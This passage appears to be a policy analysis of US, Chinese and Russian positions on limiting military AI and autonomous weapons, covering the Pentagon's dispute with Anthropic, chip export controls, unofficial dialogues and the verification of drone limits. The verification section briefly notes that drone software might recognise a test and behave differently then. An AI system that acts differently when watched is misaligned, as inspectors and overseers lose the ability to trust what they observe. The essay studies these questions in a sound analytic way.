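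Washington is also building an organisation around these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars, so an army needs a system for adapting quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). The plan puts buying and fighting under one commander and creates careers for specialists in autonomous weapons.

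A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a 7 January deadline for nominating the commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command and aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its leaders want new powers from Congress, but wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing ones if Congress did not act. Limits will probably be harder for a president to accept once a four-star officer and thousands of specialists depend on autonomous weapons, as Legro's work on military culture suggests.

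### Is existing law enough?

American diplomats say that the rules of war already require human judgement where it matters, such as when telling soldiers from civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the United States also opposes a fixed standard because a gun that shoots down incoming drones may need less supervision than a loitering munition over a city. Pentagon policy therefore calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

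American diplomats add that fixed standards would hold their forces back against enemies who don't follow them. Perfect verification would answer that objection, because the enemy would have to follow the same rule. It would not answer their other objection, that one standard can't suit every weapon. That objection has some merit, since a crew defending a ship against a dozen fast missiles can't approve each shot separately. But a treaty could set different rules for different weapons, so this is a better argument against one universal threshold than against all binding rules.

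The United States has not always ruled out a treaty. A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiations were likely to fail while governments held such different views, and that governments should first clarify how existing law applies. Only then could they "responsibly develop" a treaty. This order is reasonable, but it also suits a government that would prefer never to negotiate one.

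### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration has also refused limits from an American company. In the January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts.

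The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

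The US government could reject limits from Anthropic, its own supplier, and still accept them in a treaty with China. Anthropic's terms would have restricted only American forces, whereas a treaty would offer Chinese restraint in return. The dispute was also partly about who sets the limits. The Lieber Institute notes that the Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI refers to existing policy requirements for human control. The Pentagon could accept that wording because it can change its own policy whenever it likes. A treaty would take away some of that freedom, so the dispute is still a bad sign for binding rules.

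### What China hopes to gain

China's leaders see AI as a way to catch up with a stronger military power. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) writes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, which are due to be largely modernised by 2035 and "world-class" by mid-century. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes the current five-year plan's instruction to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". The phrase covers the whole economy, so it shows how important AI is to Beijing but gives little information about particular weapons.

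If the United States and China both gave up autonomous weapons, the older American advantages would count for more. The United States has more recent combat experience, more aircraft carriers and a network of allies, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Swarms of cheap drones could threaten an expensive American ship, and China has the factories to build them in enormous numbers. Software that advises commanders might also partly make up for Chinese officers' inexperience.

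Beijing's public position fits these interests. At a Geneva conference in 2021, Ambassador Li Song said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. This principle would mainly constrain the leading country, which Beijing presumably took to be the United States. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW calls for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs".

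### What China would ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sets out the government's proposed ban. Chinese delegates first proposed the same five features in 2018, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The table lists each feature with an example of a weapon that lacks it.

| Feature of an "unacceptable" weapon | China's definition | A weapon that falls outside |
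|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It has enough explosive charge, and the means, to kill | A drone that only finds targets for other weapons |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | A drone whose operator must confirm one step of the attack |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone with a working recall command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone that attacks only tanks |
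| Evolution | It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect | A drone whose software stays fixed in flight, even if engineers retrain it every night |

A weapon that lacks any one of the five features escapes the ban. One of those features is indiscriminate effect, which existing law already forbids, so China could sign the ban without giving up any useful system. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that this five-feature threshold did not change through the 2025 talks and allows weapons that a person merely supervises.

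China's definition of an "acceptable" weapon is much stricter. Such a weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A drone that attacks only tanks is not unacceptable, since it discriminates between targets, but if jamming stops it from receiving a recall order, it is not acceptable either. The working paper does not explain how to treat weapons that are neither acceptable nor unacceptable, which probably include many of those that armies most want.

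China would have to give up a lot if it applied its own test for acceptable weapons to that gap. But it proposes that each country decide for itself how to regulate acceptable weapons, and warns that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. It supports a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. China has a reasonable case for settling what a treaty covers before negotiating one. But any party can block that agreement under the CCW's consensus rule, so the condition may never be met.

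### Russia's war

Russia would have to apply any new limit in a war it is fighting. Ukraine jams Russian drones, so Russian commanders have the same reason as Ukrainian ones to want drones that can finish an attack without an operator. A ban would also waste whatever Russia has spent on developing them. Like the Americans, Russian diplomats in Geneva argue that existing law is enough.

The military argument is less clear if both armies obey the same limit. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and relies heavily on drones to compensate, so it might lose at least as much as Russia would. A mutual ban could even benefit Russia militarily. Russia may therefore be refusing partly because others could use binding rules against it.

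Russia's conduct in Geneva supports this suspicion. At a preparatory meeting in 2026, its delegate objected to campaign groups making "accusatory, politicized statements" about member states and wanted them to speak only on subjects they specialise in, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights also led Russia to block the agenda on the first day of the November conference. Russia may also have blocked it to delay negotiations. A new treaty would give campaigners and hostile governments another standard by which to judge Russia's conduct in Ukraine.

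Smaller military powers have similar interests. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen states opposed to a binding instrument, including Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Israel makes and exports loitering munitions and expects to keep fighting enemies that a treaty would not bind. India has called a treaty premature and would be unlikely to accept limits that neighbouring China or Pakistan refused.

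### Why leader and follower both resist a freeze

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China wants limits on AI because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware that runs them. They also expect China to cheat. But even if everyone complied, a slowdown could help a follower if it stopped the leader from advancing while the follower copied what the leader had already done.

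Beijing has the opposite worry about nuclear weapons, that a freeze would make the American advantage permanent. Both arguments can be right, because a freeze at present levels preserves the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling lets the follower catch up. The table uses invented scores for military AI, with the leader at 100 and the follower at 70.

| Arrangement | Leader after four years | Follower after four years | Leader's advantage |
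|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Common ceiling of 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| No limit, as the leader expects | 160 | 110 | 50 |
| No limit, as the follower expects | 140 | 150 | −10 |

Suppose each country cares only about its relative position. The leader expects to be 50 points ahead if the race continues, so it sees both a freeze and a ceiling as losses. The follower expects to end up 10 points ahead, so it also rejects both. Each government can believe its own forecast, though at most one can be right. If they shared a forecast, the country expected to be behind would have reason to accept a limit, but the other would have less reason to offer one.

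Qi writes that neither China nor the United States is likely to make the first concession on military AI, and that their rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each side also hopes new technology will shift the balance in its favour. Reassurance can't solve that, because a country that hopes to get ahead wants more than an assurance that its rival will also stop advancing.

The United States leads in advanced models and China in small drones, so each might accept a limit where it leads in exchange for a limit where the other leads. Both governments would find this trade easier to defend at home than a single cap, but negotiators would have to decide how much computing power was equivalent to a given number of drones.

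### When uncertainty helps

Uncertainty about who will gain can also make agreement easier. In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young argued that governments find it easier to agree on fair rules when they can't tell how those rules will affect them later. Each government can then see a limit as protection in case it ends up on the losing side.

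Suppose a country values winning a race in some new weapon at 60, losing it at -100, and a mutual limit at 0. It should accept the limit if it puts its chance of winning below 62.5% and refuse if it puts it higher. At even odds, it expects to lose 20 on average by racing, while at 70% it expects to gain 12. Two governments can therefore agree if both admit they don't know who would win, but not if both are confident of winning, even though at most one of them can be right.

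Governments accepted the balloon ban of 1899 under this kind of uncertainty, but the ban did not last. Uncertainty can therefore help governments sign an agreement but not keep it, because the country that turns out to be ahead will want to leave. It would help most with uses of AI that no army has yet tested in battle. It is probably too late for uncertainty to help with attack drones, since armies in Ukraine have already learned what limited autonomy can do.

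### What the powers could lose without limits

Governments also have selfish reasons to want limits. Military AI makes mistakes, and human supervision may not catch them. Reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out suspected militants in Gaza from October 2023, suggest that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Lieber Institute cites a reported error rate of 10%. At that rate, a list of 30,000 people would include about 3,000 who were wrongly identified. The Israeli army has disputed accounts of how it used the software.

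People approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. That makes it more awkward for the American position, which depends on human judgement being a real safeguard. An army that fights with unreliable systems can also waste ammunition and hit its own troops or allies. But a government can avoid this without a treaty by testing its systems more thoroughly and giving its operators more time, and it would benefit from doing so whatever its rivals did.

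Accidental escalation is different because a country can't prevent it alone. Qi warns that AI may leave commanders less time to decide and turn an isolated incident into a wider conflict. The danger is greatest if AI helps one country find a weaker country's nuclear forces, because the weaker country might then fear losing its weapons in a first strike and feel pressure to use them early. China mentioned the risks of "strategic miscalculation" and escalation in a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes. Even if an American commander is careful, the outcome also depends on what Chinese systems do, so both countries could gain from a limit that neither would adopt by itself.

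The argument from cost is weaker. Two countries that race and finish level have wasted a great deal of money, but autonomous drones are cheap by military standards, and the new American command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying more value than it spends. Hegseth's team is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French troops in heavy armour. But the United States may resemble the French more than the English, because it has more of the modern equivalent of heavy armour than any other country. If it makes cheap autonomous weapons normal, it could mainly help its weaker enemies. Britain, with its large surface fleet, had a similar worry about submarines in 1922.

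AI-assisted weapons are already spreading beyond rich countries, as Sudan's war shows. Kania (2020), in *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, warned that transferring them to American adversaries and to armies with little regard for the law of war would also help armed groups get them. The three powers could agree to restrict exports of the most dangerous systems while keeping their own, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in 1968. They would give up some sales and influence, but little that they need for fighting one another. Such an agreement would do less than the nuclear one, because Türkiye, Iran and Israel also export drones, and armed groups can buy many of the parts in shops.

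## Why do Washington and Beijing distrust each other on AI?

American officials distrust China largely because they can't see how its armed forces use AI, and those forces have been unwilling to discuss it. Chinese distrust of the United States comes largely from its public actions, above all its restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. Both sides have some valid complaints, but several of their accusations also apply to the government making them.

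### A military that kept AI off the agenda

Gregory Allen used to direct strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), he revealed that the Chinese military had twice refused to put the risks of military AI on the agenda when the Pentagon asked to discuss them. Prominent Chinese figures were publicly calling for such talks in the same period. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, wrote in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules on AI.

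Allen argues that China gains a good reputation by calling for dialogue while avoiding the drawbacks of taking part. The United States already publishes a lot about how it manages the risks of its own military AI, so China can learn about these practices without offering anything in return. American officials know very little about how the Chinese military tests its AI systems or guards against accidents.

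China's Foreign Ministry can't speak for the country's armed forces, because they belong to the Communist Party and the ministry belongs to the government. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists five Chinese government agencies and the party's foreign affairs office at the Geneva talks of May 2024, but not the defence ministry. It doesn't mention the Pentagon in the American delegation either.

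Allen's account is first-hand, but it is one side's version and is four years old. It also doesn't show that Beijing can't commit its armed forces. Xi chairs the commission that commands them, and he agreed with Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader can make a one-sentence promise like that without involving many officers. Writing detailed rules on testing or drone behaviour would require people who know the weapons, so the military's absence is still a serious obstacle.

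Some Chinese experts don't seem in a hurry to remove the distrust between Washington and Beijing. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advises the two countries to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues".

### Civilian companies and the armed forces

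Many American analysts also worry that Chinese technology companies serve the military. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes "rapid response groups" that China's military established in 2018 to find promising commercial technology and connect it with military users. The groups have been active in cities including Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. A chip or model that a foreign company sells to a Chinese business could reach the armed forces this way without the seller's knowledge.

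The worry is reasonable, but the United States is doing something similar, as Hegseth's January memo on commercial models shows. Leading American developers also let a government centre evaluate their models. Asia Society notes that such cooperation can make Beijing think these companies are becoming part of the American security state.

American companies have more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse their government. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court, and a Chinese company would find it much harder to challenge its own government that way. This freedom probably doesn't reassure Chinese planners much, because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier.

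### The model-copying accusations

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi visited Washington, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of having copied American AI models since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) identifies the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

In this method, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. According to *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026), the agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate research technique but objected to Chinese companies using it on an industrial scale to extract abilities that American developers had restricted.

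Reuters reported in November that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The accusation is weak evidence about whether China would keep a weapons treaty, because it concerns what companies did with other companies' products. It may still make an agreement harder to reach. If Chinese developers can quickly copy what they see of American models, American officials have a reason to show them less. Asia Society describes how this affects safety talks. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, and people in Washington can easily take that as a request for American technology.

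### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think China would sign an AI agreement because it intends to break it. In their view, American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. The agreement would then restrain only American companies. They point to China's record on trade agreements, and to German and Soviet violations of arms control.

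They also cite a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, though they say an AI model largely wrote this part of their article. A group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding software against about thirty targets, and the software carried out 80 to 90% of the work by itself. About four of the attempts succeeded.

The two countries' legal systems do differ, which fits Morrow's finding that ratifying a treaty changes the behaviour of democracies but not of other governments. The hacking is less relevant, because spying doesn't violate an arms control agreement and both countries do it. If China were happy to sign promises and ignore them, it would probably have signed more of them. It declined to endorse the American declaration of 2023 and the Seoul blueprint of 2024, although nobody could have checked its compliance with either.

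Dodge and Hochberg could fairly reply that China had nothing to gain by signing, because neither text would have slowed the United States down. But that leaves them with no AI case on which to test their prediction. Their best evidence is still the Soviet germ weapons programme, in which a secretive government broke a treaty that had no inspections. That evidence supports insisting on verification more strongly than it supports refusing to negotiate.

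Other Americans see less risk in talking. CNAS, a research institute in Washington, argues that the United States can speak with confidence because it already has a policy on military AI (CNAS 2026). It doesn't expect the rivals to settle their differences and hopes only that talks will help prevent AI from causing a crisis. Washington could pursue that aim even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about cheating.

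### Chips and containment

China's main grievance is American export controls. Training the most advanced AI models takes large numbers of powerful chips, and the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China. A Chinese company can get around the restriction by renting such chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and training its model over the internet.

The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Under the new rule, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely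 than most to pass the chips on to China.

Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two countries' common understandings. More broadly, Xiao writes that China sees American export controls, investment screening and blacklists of Chinese companies as efforts to contain its AI development, preserve American dominance and deny it a "legitimate right to technological progress".

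American officials openly say that they want to stay ahead. In May, Bessent called keeping the lead over China "of utmost importance" and said the US lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Dodge and Hochberg, who are not officials, want the United States to deny China the technology "as broadly as possible". So Chinese officials are right to think that Washington is trying to keep China behind in AI.

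It is less clear that Washington is trying to hold back China's development as a whole. The November rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The United States also left the gap open for a long time, whereas a government set on containment would probably have acted sooner. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, reports that the Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would replace an earlier licensing rule, but did nothing until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

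The export controls also have a real security purpose. The same chips can train a model that writes advertisements and one that plans air raids, and an exporter can't easily tell how a chip is used after delivery. American officials might approve civilian users and refuse military ones if they could tell which was which, but since they can't, they restrict both, and Beijing sees the restrictions as an attack on its economy.

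### Politics in Washington

The timing of the chip rule looked like a deliberate insult or a bargaining tactic, and Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before such meetings. But the Commerce Department was also under pressure at home from critics who accused it of ignoring chip smuggling. The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive the week before had drawn attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American officials had been investigating.

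The administration was also divided. Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a White House Situation Room meeting earlier in the month, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

A scandal in Washington may therefore have influenced the timing at least as much as the summit did. Chinese officials had little reason to choose the more innocent explanation. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University observes in a discussion of false videos that when trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear. An American president who delayed a chip rule to avoid offending Xi would also have to explain the delay to critics who think the controls are already too weak.

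### Who writes the rules?

Xiao (2026) reports in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that many in China see the American-led approach to AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. Some evidence supports this view. Camp and Bachman note that the United States has done much of its work on international AI rules through the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged the Trump administration to lead in setting standards for military AI, arguing that this would give Washington leverage over Beijing.

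But other countries have not always excluded China. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British summit in November 2023, and any state could endorse the American declaration on military AI. In 2024 China and the United States supported each other's UN resolutions on civilian AI. Still, China could reasonably complain that being invited to sign the American declaration matters less than helping to draft it.

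China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which Camp and Bachman think is probably meant to stop the United States from controlling the world's safety standards. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing would set its rules. According to Xiao, the Chinese hold almost the same view of American proposals, believing that Washington would set the rules.

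Each side also suspects the other of using safety concerns to slow it down. According to Xiao, many in China believe that American talk about security hides a plan to hold China back. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China talks about regulation to slow the United States.

The export controls support China's suspicion that the United States wants to hold it back better than the safety talks do. A government that wanted to use safety to restrain China would presumably press for limits on AI. Instead, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The new dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). American suspicion of China's motives is more logical, since a slowdown usually helps whoever is behind, but China has not offered to slow its own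 development either.

### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

Some Chinese and American experts have been discussing these problems since October 2019, in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The dialogue is "Track II", meaning the participants don't represent their governments. They met in neutral countries and continued through a pandemic and a change of American president, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds.

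The American and Chinese teams' most concrete product is a pair of glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team wrote its own definitions to show the other exactly what it meant. The glossaries are a modest achievement but useful, because negotiators who use the same English phrase for different things may discover the difference only after signing an agreement.

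The participants have also proposed measures for their governments. In a joint article with Xiao and others, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, suggests that the two militaries:

- exchange documents on how they test AI, without sharing code
- give notice of exercises that involve AI, such as those with drone swarms
- require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime
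- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control

Kahl recognises that anything stricter would be difficult because it is hard to tell military AI from civilian AI, and drones that use AI from drones that don't. In the same article, Sun wants the two governments to agree on military uses of AI that are completely off limits. Sun also warns that humans often have only a nominal role in systems officially under human control. This is a frank admission from a Chinese expert, since Beijing's own proposals rely on the phrase "human control", and it is just as awkward for the Pentagon.

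The two sides disagree about how trust develops. Xiao explains that Western governments tend to think rules and openness can build it gradually, while Chinese officials more often treat it as a precondition for cooperation. If so, Beijing may think it premature when Washington proposes exchanging information as a first step, and Washington may take Beijing's objection as an excuse.

The distinction is helpful but can't be a strict rule, because Xi accepted the statement on nuclear weapons when relations were poor. Xiao's advice has also changed. In November 2025, Xiao called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Four months later, Xiao considered strategic trust on AI unrealistic and recommended limited cooperation that would make miscalculation less likely even without such trust.

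It is hard to tell how much the dialogue has influenced either government. Qi writes that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" but doesn't give an example. Camp and Bachman find that most such dialogues include too few engineers and people from industry. The participants have also chosen to spend years talking to the other side, so they are probably more hopeful than their colleagues at home. Xiao cites an American defence survey and a Munich Security Conference report as evidence that people in many countries feel insecure, but that doesn't show what Americans or Chinese think about each other's AI.

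### Who gets a seat at the table

Which agency leads the talks affects what the two governments can discuss. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that in 2026 they handled AI as part of trade talks between US Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

| Channel | Main participants | What it suits | Problem for military AI |
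|---|---|---|---|
| Trade talks, 2026 | US Treasury and He Lifeng | Chips, companies and commercial models | Neither side commands any forces |
| Diplomatic talks, 2024 | White House, State Department and Chinese Foreign Ministry | General principles | The Foreign Ministry can't direct the Chinese military |
| Military talks | Pentagon and Chinese military | Weapons, exercises and accidents | The Chinese military refused the subject twice |
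| Technical talks, if they begin | Government testers and research institutes | Methods for testing models | The experts can't make decisions for their governments |

Asia Society calls the underlying difficulty an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the powerful agencies know less about advanced models than experts who have little power. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head after four days in the job because of an earlier job at Anthropic. China has no equivalent agency. Its nearest counterpart is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although some of its members do.

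China's Foreign Ministry also lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI at home, according to Asia Society. In 2024 it sent its North America and Oceania department, rather than its arms control department, to lead China's side at the Geneva talks. The Americans didn't send arms controllers to lead their side either, which suggests that neither government saw the meeting mainly as arms control. The Geneva channel ended when Trump took office. Asia Society blames the channel's reliance on general diplomats, but Trump might well have dropped a Biden project whoever had staffed it.

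The trade channel has one advantage, Bessent's closeness to Trump, but it gives the Treasury two conflicting jobs. Bessent leads the effort to build an AI dialogue with China, and the department helped write the chip rule that came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese negotiators may reasonably ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. That could produce a bargain, but a dispute over exports could also halt talks about drones.

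Asia Society argues that limited bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust. This is convincing for the testing of commercial models, where both governments say they want to talk but lack the right people. It is less convincing for weapons, because the Pentagon and the Chinese military both have plenty of officers who understand them, and the Chinese side still refused.

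### Would better relations help?

The American and Chinese complaints combine doubt about the other government's intentions with an inability to check what it is actually doing. Either problem can exist without the other. A government may be sure that a rival is hostile and still be able to count its missiles, or it may trust a partner's intentions without ever having seen its software.

| Grievance | Doubt about intentions | Inability to check | Would better relations help? |
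|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military avoids talks | Yes | Yes, since talks might reveal something | Probably |
| Chinese companies may serve the military | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Chinese companies copy models | Yes | Partly, though agencies named the companies | Only partly, because copying saves money |
| China might sign and cheat | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| American chip controls | Yes | No, the rules are public | Yes, Washington could relax them |
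| American-led rules exclude China | Yes | No | Yes, Washington could share the drafting |

Most of the Chinese grievances in the table concern public policies, which an American president could change. American grievances mostly concern things that China hides or that outsiders can't easily observe, so a change of policy in Beijing would not be enough to resolve them unless Americans could see it. China also has reason to worry about hidden activity, because it knows little about secret American military programmes.

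The two problems also reinforce each other. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will keep an agreement and a 50% chance that it will cheat every year. The table shows how confident the government should be that its rival is honest after five years without catching any cheating, assuming no false alarms. The last column starts from 80%, as it might after a period of better relations.

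| Yearly chance of catching a cheat | Confidence after five years, starting at 50% | Confidence after five years, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 60% | 99% | Over 99% |

If a government has a good chance of detecting cheating, five years without a detected violation remove almost all its doubt about the other side's compliance, even if it began with a lot. If it has no chance of detecting cheating, those years provide no evidence of compliance, so its confidence depends entirely on politics and could quickly fall again under a new president or after a quarrel over Taiwan.

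Better relations would therefore do more to ease doubts about intentions than to help either country check the other's military AI. But being unable to check would matter less if neither country expected to fight the other. The United States doesn't demand to inspect Britain's targeting software, because it doesn't expect British drones to attack its ships. China and the United States are far from that kind of relationship. Even after the friendly meetings in Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip restrictions among the things that could soon test relations between the two countries.

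## Could limits on military AI be checked?

Rivals could probably check limits on the huge computing sites that train the most advanced AI models, once engineers have built and tested some new equipment. They could not reliably check whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire. Most diplomacy on military AI nonetheless concerns weapons like the drone, while most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the computing sites.

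### A drone that waits for permission

Suppose two rivals agree that a person must approve every strike by an attack drone. An inspector from one country visits a base in the other, picks one of its 2,000 drones at random and watches a test. The drone finds a dummy tank, sends a picture to its operator and waits. The operator doesn't answer, and the drone flies on without attacking. The inspector also records a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A month after the inspector leaves, the host country's army sends every drone an update that deletes the waiting step.

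| What the inspector wants to know | Can the inspector find out? | What the answer would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Can this drone find and hit a tank? | Yes | Its range, warhead and sensors |
| Does it wait for approval today? | Yes, unless the software can recognise a test | How it picks out targets and reacts to jamming |
| Do the other drones run the same program? | Probably, from a random sample | How many drones the army has, and where |
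| Does the army keep another version on a server? | Not without searching its networks | Much of what the army stores there |
| Will the drone still wait next month? | No | Nothing, since no inspection can answer this |

Inspecting a sample of drones works well if the army has already installed forbidden software. If 5% of the drones ran it, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an army that plans to cheat in a war has no reason to install the software in peacetime. It can keep the update ready and send it out on the first night of the war.

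The two governments could try to block the update itself. Some chips have a feature called secure boot, which lets them run only software that a chosen party has approved. If both governments had to approve each version of the drone's program, neither could delete the waiting step alone. But an army whose drones were failing because of jamming would then need its enemy's permission to fix them. The army might also be able to break the lock, since it would have the drones in its own workshops. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, notes that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security feature in 2020.

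The inspection would also put an honest army at risk, because an enemy that knew how the drone recognises a tank could disguise its tanks. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that inspecting one type of drone could reveal weak points in others that use the same technology. Visits to civilian drone factories might show that the factories weren't secretly making armed models, but would also give a rival a list of sites to bomb or sabotage, along with trade secrets such as the design of power systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, but expects a lack of political will and the loss of privacy to be large barriers.

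### Missiles, warships, germs and software

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains why some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. Almost all military technology has civilian uses, so they ask two further questions about each technology.

The first factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from different production lines, where states deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. If the two uses look alike, an agreement needs more intrusive monitoring.

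The second factor is what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. High integration sharpens the transparency–security trade-off, because an inspector who comes to see one weapon will learn about many others. They place a technology in a "dead zone" for arms control when it is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

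| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Is it widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | Several treaties |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Biological agents since the 1950s | No | Yes | A ban without verification |
| Drones since 2006 | No | Yes | No agreement |
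| AI | Probably not | Increasingly | Vaynman and Volpe expect controls to fail |

The military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1962 American intelligence found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change helped make limits on missiles possible, independently of any improvement in satellite monitoring.

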